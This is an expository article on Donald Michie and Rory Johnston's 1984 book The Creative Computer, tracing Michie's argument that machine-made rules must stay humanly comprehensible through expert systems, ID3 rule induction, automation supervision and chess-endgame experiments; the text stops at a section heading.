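# Michie and Johnston's "The Creative Computer" (1984) and the case for comprehensible machine knowledge

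## The book, its authors and the expert systems of 1984

*The Creative Computer* (1984), subtitled *Machine Intelligence and Human Knowledge*, is a popular book about artificial intelligence by Donald Michie, a founder of the field in Britain, and Rory Johnston. They argue that any knowledge machines hold or produce must stay in a form that people can follow and check, within what Michie called the "human window". They expected danger where people rely on systems they cannot understand, for example in air traffic control, air defence or nuclear power.

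This account rests on Michie's papers and other published sources, not on the text of the book. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) quotes the book at some length. In a passage headed "The lunatic black box", Michie and Johnston say that the decisions of any socially responsible design must be "not only scrutable but refutable". Refutability is the stricter requirement, because people must be able to inspect the grounds for a decision and those grounds must be definite enough for somebody to show that they are wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues add that Michie did not object to opaque programs in every setting. He thought science might even gain from them, since a model that predicts well but explains nothing would prompt scientists to find the explanation themselves. His thesis is therefore narrower than a general objection to black boxes, and it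 applies most strongly where somebody has to supervise the machine and may need to overrule it.

Viking published the hardback in London on 18 October 1984, and Penguin published the paperback in 1985. That same year, William Morrow in New York published an American edition as *The Knowledge Machine* and changed the subtitle to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Man*. According to a note in the American edition, the work had first appeared in Britain "in a slightly different form". The *Mathematical Gazette* reviewed the British hardback, then priced at £12.95, in 1986.

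### The authors

Library catalogues list Rory Johnston as joint author but give no other information about him. Michie (1923–2007) won a classics scholarship to Oxford and spent the war at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where he got to know Alan Turing. According to the *Curriculum Vitae* on the website of Edinburgh's AI Applications Institute (AIAI), he devised a change to the logic of Colossus, an early electronic computer, that cut the search for the daily German code patterns from several person-weeks to a few person-hours. His talks with Turing about machines that learn from experience mattered more for the book. He took a doctorate in mammalian genetics, joined Edinburgh's department of surgical science in 1958, and returned to Turing's idea soon afterwards.

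Michie had no computer available, so in 1961 he and a colleague, Roger Chambers, built a learning machine from 304 matchboxes. The machine, called MENACE, played noughts and crosses. Each box stood for one position and held coloured beads, one colour for each possible move. The operator shook the box for the current position and made the move indicated by the bead that rolled to the front. After a win, the operator returned each bead to its box with three more of the same colour. After a draw, the operator added one extra, and after a loss, kept the beads. Good moves slowly became more likely than bad ones. MENACE learned to play well, but its boxes contained only bead counts for each position, with no general rule that a player could learn and use.

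Michie worked on the same contrast in 1968 with the memo function, a programming tool that stores each answer it computes and looks it up the next time. According to AIAI's account, every computable function has both a tabular and an algorithmic form, so a machine can either remember the answer or work it out. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes the human window in similar terms, as the class of programs whose balance of storage and computation suits human understanding.

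Michie founded Edinburgh's Experimental Programming Unit in 1965 and received a personal chair in machine intelligence in 1967. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Donald Michie* credits him, more than any other scientist, with establishing mainstream AI in the United Kingdom. The University of Edinburgh's *Professor Donald Michie* (2007) reports that he left in 1984 to found the Turing Institute in Glasgow, but the IEEE Computer Society's *Donald Michie* dates the founding to 1983.

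### How an expert system worked

In 1984, the form of AI that businesses had heard of was the expert system, a program that gives specialist advice from stored knowledge. The Butler Cox Foundation's *Expert Systems* (1983), a briefing for the foundation's members, described such programs as attempts to embody judgement and rules of thumb as well as facts. MYCIN, which diagnosed infectious diseases, had about 500 rules. Its builders wrote them by hand with medical experts, according to *What is an intelligent system?* (2020). R1, also known as XCON, worked out which components a customer's order for a VAX computer required. *A Natural History of Expert Systems* (1989) ranks it among the field's most successful programs.

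Enthusiasm went well beyond results like these. In *Giving 'em the Business*, a review of a 1984 book on commercial AI, Clocksin complained of marketing propaganda that dismayed researchers and perplexed technical managers. In a companion review of a different book, John Fox called knowledge engineering "all the rage" and noted that it had not yet supplied practical products on a large scale.

Michie explained how expert systems work in a talk in April 1984, six months before the book came out, and published it as Michie (1985), *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*. An expert system has a knowledge base of rules, each of which pairs a situation with an action, and an inference engine, the interpreter that applies the rules. It also keeps an up-to-date record of the current case, which Michie called the database. The match between the rules and this record determines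 what the system does next, whereas a conventional program follows the order of its written instructions.

The engine works in cycles. It finds every rule whose situation part fits the record, selects one by some criterion, and carries out (or "fires") its action. The action may be a conclusion, a piece of advice, a question to the user or a robot's movement. It may also change the record, so that different rules fit on the next cycle.

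An invented system for heating engineers has two rules. Under Rule A, if the radiators are cold and the pump is silent, the system concludes that the pump has stopped. Under Rule B, if the pump has stopped and its fuse is intact, the system advises a new pump. An engineer enters that the radiators are cold, the pump is silent and the fuse is intact. On the first cycle only Rule A applies, and it adds "the pump has stopped" to the record. On the second cycle Rule B applies too. The inference engine skips Rule A, which has already fired, and Rule B produces the advice. If the engineer asks why, the system displays Rule A and then Rule B.

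Michie thought that display, which serves as the explanation, worked "somewhat trivially but quite effectively". *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) treats MYCIN's answers to "why" and "how" questions as pioneering. But MYCIN could explain only the expert knowledge in its rules, and a descendant, NEOMYCIN, added the problem-solving strategy behind them. In *Explanation and dialogue* (1989), Gilbert judged that an edited trace of the program's reasoning helps people debugging a knowledge base but is of limited value to most users.

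### Why explanation belonged in the definition

In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) took the word "expert" to imply narrow specialisation and competence, and thought the productive question was how well a given program does on a specific set of tasks. Michie also required an expert system to explain and justify its decisions on demand, which he called the key clause in the customer's specification. He accepted that a program that decides well but cannot explain itself in terms a human expert can relate to might be a product of great value, but he placed it under some other heading, such as operations research or automatic control.

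The same paper gives three reasons for relabelling programs that don't explain themselves, though a new label alone makes nobody safer. First, an expert who cannot read the rules cannot correct them. Michie pictured the specialist in front of the screen, asking whether the rules made sense to her and whether she could check them in her head. Second, specialists can use readable rules as reference material without the program, as a plant pathologist did with machine-made rules for soybean diseases. The third reason is safety. Michie granted that some applications can tolerate a black box, but he excluded control software for nuclear power stations and NORAD, the American nuclear warning system. His group had just finished a two-year study for the European Economic Community, and he was already worried by the opacity of existing hand-written control software.

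Of these reasons, only the safety argument requires an explanation that an operator can use on the spot. Correcting and publishing rules happen in a laboratory, with an expert present and no time pressure. Gilbert's complaint about traces applies most strongly to explanations used on the spot.

### The bottleneck

Knowledge engineers, the computer scientists who specialised in building expert systems, interviewed specialists, drew out their expertise as rules and coded the rules. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) listed knowledge acquisition among the important problems in this work, and Michie credited him with naming it the bottleneck of applied AI. By Michie's reckoning, no more than about ten systems were earning money nearly ten years after the first laboratory demonstrations.

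If getting knowledge from experts were equally hard for every task, engineers would struggle but eventually succeed. The worse possibility was that the more complex the skill, the larger the share of it that experts hold as intuition and cannot state. Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh tested this. He called the results conclusive and reported that experts' ability to put their skill into words gave out surprisingly soon as complexity rose. He printed no figures with the claim, so its strength is hard to judge. The small number of working systems is consistent with it, though a young industry can be slow to sell for many other reasons.

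Michie's workaround was based on how experts train apprentices. Experts state few rules and mostly work through a graded series of examples, from which the apprentice reconstructs the skill. If a program could learn the same way, experts would only have to decide cases, without stating their rules. This is rule induction, the automatic production of general rules from classified examples, and by 1984 Michie's laboratory used it to build all its expert systems.

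### Rules from examples

Induction still needs two things from outside the machine. The first is a list of attributes, the measurements worth taking. Michie found that experts supply these easily even when they cannot state whole rules, and that they tend to list more than the task needs. The second is a source of correct answers, which he called an oracle. An oracle can be a human expert, a look-up table (such as a computed list of every position in a chess endgame with its true value), or the course of events. Michie described a student at Illinois, Helmut Braun, who tried two oracles for predicting the Dow-Jones index fourteen days ahead. One was a professional's archived forecasts, and the other was what the index had actually done. Michie expected better performance from the actual index figures, because a program that learns from the forecaster picks up his mistakes along with his skill.

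The standard algorithm was ID3. Ross Quinlan, a visitor from Sydney, began it at Stanford in 1978 in response to an exercise Michie had set his class, extending work from the 1960s by the psychologist Earl Hunt. ID3 produces a decision tree, a rule made of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. Suppose an engineer has ruled on six pumps (another invented case).

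| Pump | Temperature | Sound | Age | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hot | loud | old | stop |
| 2 | hot | loud | new | stop |
| 3 | cool | loud | old | run |
| 4 | cool | loud | new | run |
| 5 | hot | quiet | old | run |
| 6 | cool | quiet | new | run |

The algorithm chooses the question that leaves the least doubt about the verdict, and it measures doubt by entropy. If a share *p* of a group has the verdict "stop", the group's entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 0 when all the verdicts agree and 1 when they split evenly. Two of the six pumps must stop, so the entropy at the start is 0.92. A question about age leaves two groups of three, each with one "stop", so the entropy stays at 0.92. A question about sound lowers the average across the six pumps to 0.67, because the four loud pumps split evenly and the two quiet ones agree. Temperature lowers it most,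 to 0.46, because all three cool pumps run and only the hot ones remain in doubt. A question about sound then separates the two hot pumps that must stop from the one that can run.

The finished tree tests whether a pump is hot and, if it is, whether it is loud. The verdict is to stop a pump that is both hot and loud and to let any other run. The tree does not use age, even though the engineer thought it worth recording. It also gives a verdict on pumps that nobody has classified, such as a quiet, hot, new one, which a list of the six cases could not do.

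Those verdicts may be wrong, so for large collections ID3 starts with a small working set, builds a tree that is correct for it, and tries the tree on other cases. It discards the cases that the tree gets right and keeps the exceptions. When it has enough exceptions, it adds them to the working set, discards the tree and builds a new one from scratch. Michie admitted that this shocked people, who prefer to patch a theory. A hard problem might take 19 or 20 rounds, and only a test on every possible case can guarantee that the final tree is right.

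Exceptions make a decision tree larger. If the engineer now rules that a quiet, hot, new pump must stop, two questions are no longer enough, and the pump's age has to be added back as a third. A tree with three questions is still easy to follow. Quinlan's trees for hard chess problems had dozens. They were fast and accurate, but when Michie's colleagues showed one to a chess master, he could not understand any part of it.

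## Why machine knowledge should fit human understanding

The tree that baffled the chess master was accurate, so greater accuracy would not have helped him. Michie attributed this kind of problem to a program's balance between storing answers and working them out. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning. II* (1982), he wrote that a spectrum of "equally complete and correct" programs lies between the two extremes. The human window is the part of that spectrum that people can follow.

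### The trade-off between memory and calculation

Multiplication is a simple example, though Michie's own examples came from chess. Suppose a program has to multiply any two two-digit numbers, such as 47 and 68. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so a complete table holds 90 × 90 = 8,100 products, and the program needs only one look-up. Without a table, the program can start at 68 and add 68 another 46 times. The school method uses a few steps and a small table of the 81 products of the digits 1 to 9. It splits the problem into 40 × 60 = 2,400, 40 × 8 = 320, 7 × 60 = 420 and 7 × 8 = 56, and adds the results to get 3,196.

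| Method | Products stored | Work for 47 × 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete table | 8,100 | 1 look-up |
| Repeated addition | 0 | 46 additions |
| School method | 81 | 4 look-ups, 3 additions |

Suppose somebody mistyped the entry in the big table as 3,169. A person who has only the table cannot notice the error, but one who knows the school method sees at once that the answer must end in 6, because 7 × 8 is 56. Repeated addition is easy to understand, but few people could do 46 additions in their heads without losing their place.

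Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* describes these two failings. People can look things up in a complete table, as they would in a telephone directory, but the entries come without reasons, so the table is "human-executable" without being "human-intelligible". A long calculation from simple rules is intelligible, but people cannot carry it out. Knowledge falls within the human window when people can both use and understand it.

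Michie took his evidence from a computing conference in Toronto in 1977. Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories had computed the best play for both sides in one chess ending, king and queen against king and rook, and stored it in a table of about four million entries. Chess masters expect to win this ending with the queen. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, repeatedly tried to beat Thompson's table and failed. When they wanted to know the main ideas behind its defence, Thompson could not tell them, because the table held only moves. Michie called the missing part a conceptual interface, a phrase he also used in the title of *Problems of the Conceptual Interface Between Machine and Human Problem-Solvers* (1980). Two players at one event are weak evidence of how well people play against such tables, but the table would have lacked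 an explanation whoever played against it.

The opposite kind of program for the same ending consists of the rules of chess and an instruction to search through every move and reply. This program is short enough for a person to check for mistakes, but a person cannot carry it out because most positions are many moves from the end. A chess expert works somewhere in between, splitting the ending into stages, each with a goal such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and looking only as far ahead as the next goal.

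Programs of this middle kind once had a practical attraction too. In *High-Road and Low-Road Programs* (1982), Michie described problems for which every short program is too slow and every fast one too large. One example was transport scheduling, for which organisations had usually relied on a human expert to find an acceptable approximation. Van Emden and Vellino calculate that in an idealised market the cheapest computer able to play the queen-and-rook ending would also run a program from the middle of the spectrum, but they concede that even the cheapest computer on sale can now hold the full table. Cheap computing therefore removes one reason to write readable programs, so people who want them have to request them explicitly.

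### The argument in steps

Michie made his case in pieces, in papers and talks from 1977 to 1988. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. For many tasks, correct programs exist at many different balances of memory and calculation.
2. People can memorise little and calculate little, so they can follow only the programs in the middle.
3. Some machines do such critical work that a person must watch over them and be able to step in.
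4. A person who cannot follow a program's reasons cannot judge when to step in.
5. Programmers who aim only at performance tend to produce programs that people cannot follow.
6. Therefore, programmers of critical systems must deliberately keep them inside the human window.

Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, a report for the US Army, named this requirement the "principle of symmetry". Under this principle, useful knowledge takes the form of rules that both computers and human brains can interpret. They thought it dangerous to automate air traffic control or nuclear accident warnings without following the principle.

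The multiplication and chess examples support the claims about memory and calculation. The claims about supervision need evidence from workplaces, because a person can sometimes check an answer without following how a program found it.

### Machines that people had to supervise

The clearest case came from the steel company Hoogovens, which automated a hot-strip mill in the 1970s. In such a mill, a series of rollers presses a slab of hot steel into thin sheet. Each set of rollers has to run faster than the one before, and errors in the speeds can bring the whole line to an extremely expensive stop. The company put a computer in charge of the mill, which operators had previously controlled themselves, found the results unsatisfactory, and kept the operators on as supervisors who could override it. The operators could not make sense of what the line did under computer control. At first they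 were tempted to intervene when the computer was working more accurately than they could, and after they learned to hold back, they failed to intervene when they needed to.

Van Emden and Vellino retell this story from a 1977 *New Scientist* article by Hedley Voysey, and a National Academies bibliography lists a 1976 British Steel report on human factors at the mill. The story fits Michie's argument well, because the operators made both kinds of mistake even though people in their job had once run the mill without a computer. But nobody compared the computer with one that the operators could understand, so part of the trouble may have come from boredom or the speed of the line.

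Michie made a much broader claim in his 1984 talk, that in "numerous areas" control software was already "more opaque than is safe". He based it on the European study, which was probably the report he wrote with Danny Kopec in 1983, but he gave no count of systems and no example of an accident. He expected the problem to grow because rule induction would make unreadable code easy to produce. His industrial associates had already come across such code in process control and in programs that find faults in circuit boards.

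Nuclear power and NORAD, Michie's two examples, both had alarming failures in 1979, but neither failure is good evidence that opaque programs cause accidents. According to Furet's *New concepts in control-room design*, the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant showed that operators can suffer from "information overload". A system that gave an overloaded operator a page of rules would make matters worse, so an explanation has to be short as well as clear. At NORAD, according to the conference slides *Epic Incidents of History*, an officer entered simulation data into the missile warning system, and the military almost retaliated against an attack that did not exist. The rule that raised the alarm may have been readable, but an explanation of the alarm would have helped the officers only if it included the source of the data.

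### The supervisor's job

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, looked at the same problem from the supervisor's side. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. The computer decides faster, considers more factors and uses more exact criteria, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens. At best, the operator can judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no reliable way to judge that either, which is why Bainbridge called the monitoring "an impossible task".

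Her remedy is close to Michie's. She wrote that when an operator must monitor the details, the computer should use methods, criteria and a rate that the operator can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace its decisions back to where the disagreement begins. Rate matters in addition to the trade-off between memory and calculation, because a program may use only a small table and a few steps, as the school method does, and still process cases much faster than a person can check them.

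Bainbridge also described difficulties that would remain even if every program were readable. Even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Operators who only watch lose the skill to take over, and they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal. They also lack a feel for the current state of the plant, which manual operators built up by coming into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Checking the computer also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

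Some failures happen too fast for anyone to use an explanation. In a pressurised-water reactor, a fault can develop within a few seconds. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to such failures, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. This weakens Michie's nuclear example as an argument for giving operators explanations during a fault. Readable control software would be more useful before the reactor starts up, when engineers have time to check the rules for mistakes, and after a fault, when investigators need to find the cause.

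### How much has to be readable

Slatter, in *Cognitive Emulation in Expert System Design*, reviewed the arguments for and against modelling expert systems on human thinking. People forget, distort what they remember and handle probability badly, and experts disagree with one another. A system modelled purely on one expert would copy that person's weaknesses. An argument for modelling systems on human thinking is that users are more likely to accept a system they can understand. MYCIN was a technical success, but its intended users never took it up for daily work. Slatter concluded that designers should imitate human thinking selectively.

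Michie wanted machines to produce rules that people could understand, without requiring the machines to imitate human thinking. People can follow a good rule that no expert had thought of, as the plant pathologist did with the machine-made rules for soybean diseases. The human weaknesses Slatter lists are therefore a reason to let machines find the rules, but they don't count against making the rules readable.

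Slatter also describes a practical alternative that some engineers preferred. They took readable rules from an expert, converted them into a more efficient form for the computer, and translated them back only for the user. If the conversion is exact, supervisors lose nothing, because any mistake in the fast version also appears in the readable one. But this does not help with a rule like Quinlan's, which had no readable version, so somebody would have to write one and show that it matched the rule.

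Readers may need knowledge of their own to judge even a readable rule. An engineer who reads the two rules of the invented heating system can object that a power cut would also stop the pump and leave its fuse intact, and so keep the old pump. The rules give her a specific claim to reject, but she has to know about power cuts to reject it. A householder without that knowledge would follow the same rules and buy a new pump.

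Some tasks may have no correct program inside the human window. According to van Emden and Vellino, Michie thought researchers had to find out for each task whether a window existed. Where none exists, people must do without the machine or accept one they cannot understand. Michie hoped to avoid this choice for the hardest problems, and by 1988 he and Hayes-Michie were trying to build programs that would develop new concepts and teach them to human experts.

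### The debate with Weizenbaum

In 1984 Michie defended artificial intelligence on the television programme *Voices* against Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, an early program that imitated conversation, and was troubled that people attributed human qualities to it. In a 1976 book he argued that computers should never make important decisions, because they lack compassion and wisdom.

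Tebbutt (1984), in the magazine column *Good Data Going Bad*, called the programme "dreadful". He thought Michie looked smug and interrupted too much, while Weizenbaum struggled for words. According to Tebbutt, who drew on Weizenbaum's writings as well as the broadcast, Weizenbaum held that computer systems were already growing beyond human comprehension and that human values played no part in their deliberations.

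Explanation answers only a small part of the complaint about values. Readable rules show which facts a system uses, so a reader may notice that a city-planning program ignores what the residents want. But the reader has to think of the residents first, and the rules cannot settle how much their wishes should count. Michie's requirement lets a person overrule the machine, but that person has to supply the compassion.

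One of Weizenbaum's examples raises a different difficulty. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft bombed off-limits targets in Cambodia. By Tebbutt's account, a local computer replaced the coordinates of these targets with legitimate ones in Vietnam before sending the details to the Pentagon. People there trusted the mission summaries because a computer had produced them. Whoever programmed the local computer presumably understood it. The Pentagon's computer could have accurately explained every line of its summary by pointing to the coordinates it had received, but the explanation would have been useless because officials could have discovered the deception only by inspecting the local computer too.

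Michie and Weizenbaum were closer on the charge that systems had outgrown human understanding, since the European study had raised the same worry for Michie. Weizenbaum was more pessimistic about what would follow. Nobody could dismantle the existing systems without replacing them, and he expected the replacements to be more advanced, with consequences nobody could foresee. Tebbutt thought that replacements able to explain their reasoning, as Michie proposed, might improve on existing computers, "assuming they are allowed time". But nobody can add a truthful explanation to a program that nobody understands, so engineers could apply Michie's remedy only if they were prepared to rewrite the system. They would also have to produce readable rules for problems of that size, and Michie's laboratory was still learning to do this for chess endings.

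## Experiments with machine-made rules, 1976 to 1988

Michie's first convincing example of an expert system built entirely from examples came from farming. *An Application of Variable-Valued Logic to Inductive Learning of Plant Disease Diagnostic Rules* (Michalski, Chilausky and Jacobsen, 1976) compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. Jacobsen, a plant pathologist who specialised in soybeans, stated one set in dialogue, and a program induced the other from diagnosed cases.

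According to Michie, the study covered 19 common diseases and used 35 descriptors for each plant, each with two to seven possible values. The program learned from 307 cases with confirmed diagnoses, and the team tested its rules and Jacobsen's on 376 new cases. Jacobsen's rules were right 83% of the time, with about 64 mistakes. The program's rules were right more than 99% of the time, with one mistake. Jacobsen then worked hard on his rules and got them to 93%, or about 26 mistakes, before he gave them up and adopted the program's rules as his reference.

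The 83% measures the rules that Jacobsen could state, which may be much less accurate than his own diagnoses. Michie gives no score for Jacobsen diagnosing the 376 plants himself. If he would have got nearly all of them right, the gap between his diagnoses and his rules shows how much of his skill he could not put into words. If he would have made dozens of mistakes too, the program learned more from the confirmed diagnoses than he had from experience. Either result would satisfy somebody building a diagnostic system, but only the first supports Michie's claim about experts. Jacobsen's decision to use the machine's rules is better evidence that they were readable, although he was one specialist and a member of the team.

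Michalski and Chilausky published a second soybean study in 1980. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, describes it as a more detailed comparison, with new material and several sources of expert knowledge. The induced rules again performed better than the expert-derived rules, but Shapiro rated their transparency to users as only "reasonable, although not ideal". The 1980 paper's abstract, reprinted as Chilausky (1999), also reports an advantage for induction. The percentages above belong to the 1976 study. Bratko and Michie give the same 83% and 99% for that study in *Some comments on rule induction*, but Michie is an author of both accounts, so they are not independent confirmation. *Soybean Disease Diagnosis* (1992), an email between researchers, discusses differences between the 1980 paper and two versions of the data files then in circulation, so a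 rerun on those files may not repeat the published experiment.

### Quinlan's chess trees

In 1978 Michie set his Stanford class a problem from the chess ending of king and rook against king and knight. The program had to recognise positions in which the knight's side is to move and cannot stop the rook's side from capturing the knight or giving checkmate on the next move. A chess master recognises such a position in a few seconds. Quinlan solved the problem with ID3 and went on to a harder version, in which the rook's side moves first and must find a move that leads to such a position. Masters can need half a minute for this version and occasionally get it wrong.

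ID3's cycle of building a tree, collecting exceptions and starting again can get stuck. Suppose two of the pumps in the earlier example were both hot, loud and old, but the engineer had stopped one and let the other run. No tree could separate them, because every question has the same answer for both. Shapiro calls this a clash. Either the engineer made a mistake about one pump or the list lacks an attribute that distinguishes them, and only a person can find out which.

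Quinlan needed 49 attributes to avoid this problem. From 715 example positions, ID3 then made a tree with 177 nodes, equivalent to 84 tests, in 34 seconds on a Cyber 172 mainframe. Quinlan had also spent months writing the best search program he could for the same task, acting as both chess expert and programmer. The tree was equally accurate and ran five times faster. This is a fair comparison of running speed, at least with one programmer's best effort. As Michie acknowledged, the 34 seconds leave out the human work of finding the attributes, so they cannot be compared with the months spent on the search program.

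The chess master could make nothing of the tree and experienced what Michie called "a total blackout". Michie added that his laboratory had repeatedly seen the same thing with other chess material, but he did not say how many masters had looked at such trees or what they were asked to do. Fewer rules would not necessarily have helped. Shapiro mentions a 1977 program by D. Beal for king and pawn against king that needed only 48 rules. It was correct and very fast, but people who inspected the rules found them completely opaque.

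### Splitting the problem into parts

Shapiro, a doctoral student at Edinburgh, wanted induced rules that a person could understand and check mentally against any case. His method, structured induction, divides a large task into smaller ones, a practice borrowed from ordinary programming. An expert first names the questions that matter for the whole problem. Any question that a programmer can code directly becomes an attribute. The expert splits the others into simpler questions until a programmer can code them all.

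Induction then proceeds from the bottom up. For each small problem, the expert supplies examples, ID3 builds a tree, and the expert tries the tree on further cases until satisfied with it. The finished tree acts as a single question in the problem at the next level.

Shapiro tried this on two endings. In the first, White has a king and pawn against a lone king, and the rules must separate wins from draws in 83,622 legal positions with Black to move. In the second, White has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from promotion, against a king and rook. White moves first, and the rules must decide whether White can win each of 209,718 positions. No chess book that Shapiro consulted covered the second ending, and the masters he asked thought nobody could write complete rules for it by hand.

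The top tree for the second ending has five questions. Black does not lose if White can neither take the rook nor promote the pawn safely, so most of the questions concern ways to delay the promotion. One such way is the skewer, in which the rook checks the king and, when the king moves, captures the new queen behind it.

| Question, in order | Verdict if yes | Positions decided |
|---|---|---|
| Can White capture the rook safely? | won | 21,391 |
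| Does Black have a simple way to delay promotion? | not won | 43,663 |
| Does Black control the promotion square? | not won | 36,081 |
| Is White in stalemate? | not won | 48 |
| Does Black threaten a delayed skewer? | not won | 101 |
| None of these | won | 108,434 |

The question about simple delays has its own tree, with questions about checkmate threats, checks and double attacks, some of which lead to further trees. The full solution has nine trees on four levels. None has more than seven questions, and each runs in a nearly straight line, so most answers settle the matter at once.

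For the second ending, people supplied all the examples at first, because the complete table did not yet exist. Shapiro and two graduate students at the University of Illinois, none of them an expert player, split the problem and produced the first 101 examples in four person-weeks. Danny Kopec, an American national master and former Scottish champion, then tried to break the rules with new positions. When the table became available, Shapiro could count the mistakes at each stage. The first version was 99.1% accurate, misjudging 1,918 positions. The number of mistakes fell to 227 after 181 examples, 69 after 261, and 15 after 364. Kopec's part of the work took another six person-weeks, longer than it had taken to reach 99.1%.

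Shapiro corrected the remaining 15 mistakes in under two hours. He used self-commenting, a facility proposed by Michie that printed each question and its answer as the program ran, showing where a wrong verdict began. Earlier mistakes of similar subtlety had taken about twenty times as long. A disagreement with the rules also exposed an error in the table, which listed a stalemate as a win for White.

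### Did the split trees work better?

Shapiro also gave ID3 all the low-level attributes at once, without the division into parts. He made 128 of these unstructured trees for the first ending and 50 for the second.

| | First ending, structured | First ending, unstructured | Second ending, structured | Second ending, unstructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
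| Examples needed | 60 | 304 | 61 | 175 |
| Average cost per position | 19.1 milliseconds | 23.9 milliseconds | 0.135 kilobyte-seconds | 0.114 kilobyte-seconds |

A kilobyte-second is one kilobyte of memory used for one second. In the first ending, the structured rules ran somewhat faster than the average unstructured tree, though 36 of the 128 unstructured trees used fewer resources. In the second ending, structure made the rules use more resources, which Shapiro thought a small sacrifice for rules that people could understand. The unstructured trees also benefited from the structured work, because they used attributes that came out of it. Shapiro did not know how he would have found a sufficient set of attributes otherwise.

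The larger benefit of the structured solution was that it needed fewer examples. When Shapiro trained 66 unstructured trees on the 61 examples that had been enough for the structured solution, they were right only 72% of the time on average. Calling every position a win would score 62%. Measured by entropy, these trees removed 0.151 of the initial 0.959 bits of uncertainty about each verdict. Shapiro credited the other 0.808 bits, or 84%, to the expert's division of the problem. He conceded that ID3 may cope badly with many attributes at a time, which would exaggerate the figure. But even if the true figure is half that, people contributed a great deal of the knowledge in these machine-made rules before any training took place.

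Accuracy and speed were measured, but Shapiro rated readability by his own judgment. He called the unstructured trees "poor", the structured trees made from a complete table "good", and those made from an expert's examples "excellent". His rule of thumb was that people can handle straight trees of up to about seven tests. Nobody timed readers applying the rules, or compared players who had studied them with players who had not, as later researchers did with other machine-made rules. Kopec's recorded opinion covers only the explanation for a single position. Of three versions, he preferred the shortest, which leaves out tests that did not affect the verdict. He had also supplied 263 of the examples, so he knew the ending far better than a new reader would.

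Shapiro found two weaknesses that were not obvious from the trees themselves. In the first ending, he and his colleagues had often altered an attribute to correct a single wrong verdict, which made the code behind a simple-looking question cumbersome and hard to follow. A short tree of such questions is still obscure, because the complexity has moved into the code. In the second ending, ID3 left out the question about checkmate because other questions already gave the right verdict. In one position where Black has checkmated White, the rules correctly classify the position as not won for White, but the stated reason is that the white king stands in the pawn's way. This explanation accurately describes what the program did, but a chess player would find it perverse.

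Shapiro also suggested giving up a little accuracy to stay inside the human window. When he dropped two attributes for rare cases, one tree in the first ending shrank from 17 nodes to 13 and still classified 99.998% of positions correctly. A chess player can look up the exceptions, but before anyone used such a rule to control a reactor, somebody would have to know which cases it gets wrong.

### Outside the chessboard

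Researchers could check every chess verdict against a complete table, but weather forecasters have no such table. WILLARD, a system for predicting severe thunderstorms in the central United States, was an early attempt to use structured induction in weather forecasting. Its builders divided the forecast into 30 modules and induced a rule for each, using about 140 examples from a possible nine million situations. WILLARD could explain its reasoning in full, and Michie reported, without giving scores, that it compared favourably with the national storm forecasting centre "over a number of test cases".

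A sister system, EARL, diagnosed faults in large electrical transformers and agreed in all 30 test cases with the expert whose knowledge it was built on. This agreement shows that EARL had captured the expert's judgement, but both could have been wrong about the same transformer. Shapiro asked how well his methods would work where the expert's own answers are speculative or impossible to verify, which cannot be determined from the chess results.

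### Experts against complete tables

Michie's group also wanted to know how much people could learn about problems that no expert understood. They chose the chess ending of two bishops against a knight, which players had long considered a draw if the defender reached a position published in 1851. In 1983, Thompson's computed table showed that the bishops win from almost every position, though the win can take 66 moves.

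John Roycroft, an endgame scholar and magazine editor, agreed to be the subject of the new experiment. In an earlier test against a table, he had played king and rook against king and knight without an inferior move. From October 1984 to January 1985 he studied the bishops' ending from books and a few sample solutions, with no access to the table, and kept a record of his thinking that ran to over 200 pages. He then took the bishops' side in ten positions against the table's perfect defence. He won eight and abandoned the other two after 70 and 69 moves. His account of the experiment, *Expert Against Oracle* (1988), appeared in Michie and Hayes-Michie's report to the US Army.

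Roycroft's efficiency was 38%, so perfect play would have needed 38 moves for every 100 he made. He called the measure crude because his score would have been higher if he had abandoned the two failures at the start. Michie and Hayes-Michie concluded that he had achieved at least partial mastery. The ten games show how far one dedicated specialist could get without much help from the machine. He was to be given free use of the table and tested again, but he wrote his account before the second test, so it contains no evidence that the table taught him anything. He also had no induced rules to study.

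Michie and Hayes-Michie expected the endgame of queen against two bishops to be harder still. They sent thirteen players and analysts a perfect 71-move win from it and asked them to describe its main features. The report calls all thirteen grandmasters, but its list gives that title to only four. Three replied, and all three asked to remain anonymous.

The three disagreed about whether the win had stages. One saw no special phases. Another divided it into 10 moves to free the white king, 33 to squeeze the black pieces and 28 to drive them into a corner, and compared the queen to a sheepdog. The third wrote by far the longest analysis and described several phases, but then wondered whether players invent them, asking "are they really there?" This respondent recognised every manoeuvre but could find no pattern that would tell a player which to use next.

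Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the other ten did not reply because the complexity of the problem had awed them. They may be right, but busy people ignore letters for many reasons. Those who did reply had only one line of play to work from. Their answers still illustrate the problem Berliner and Day had met in Toronto, since a list of perfect moves gave even strong analysts little idea of the plan.

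### Who supplies the attributes

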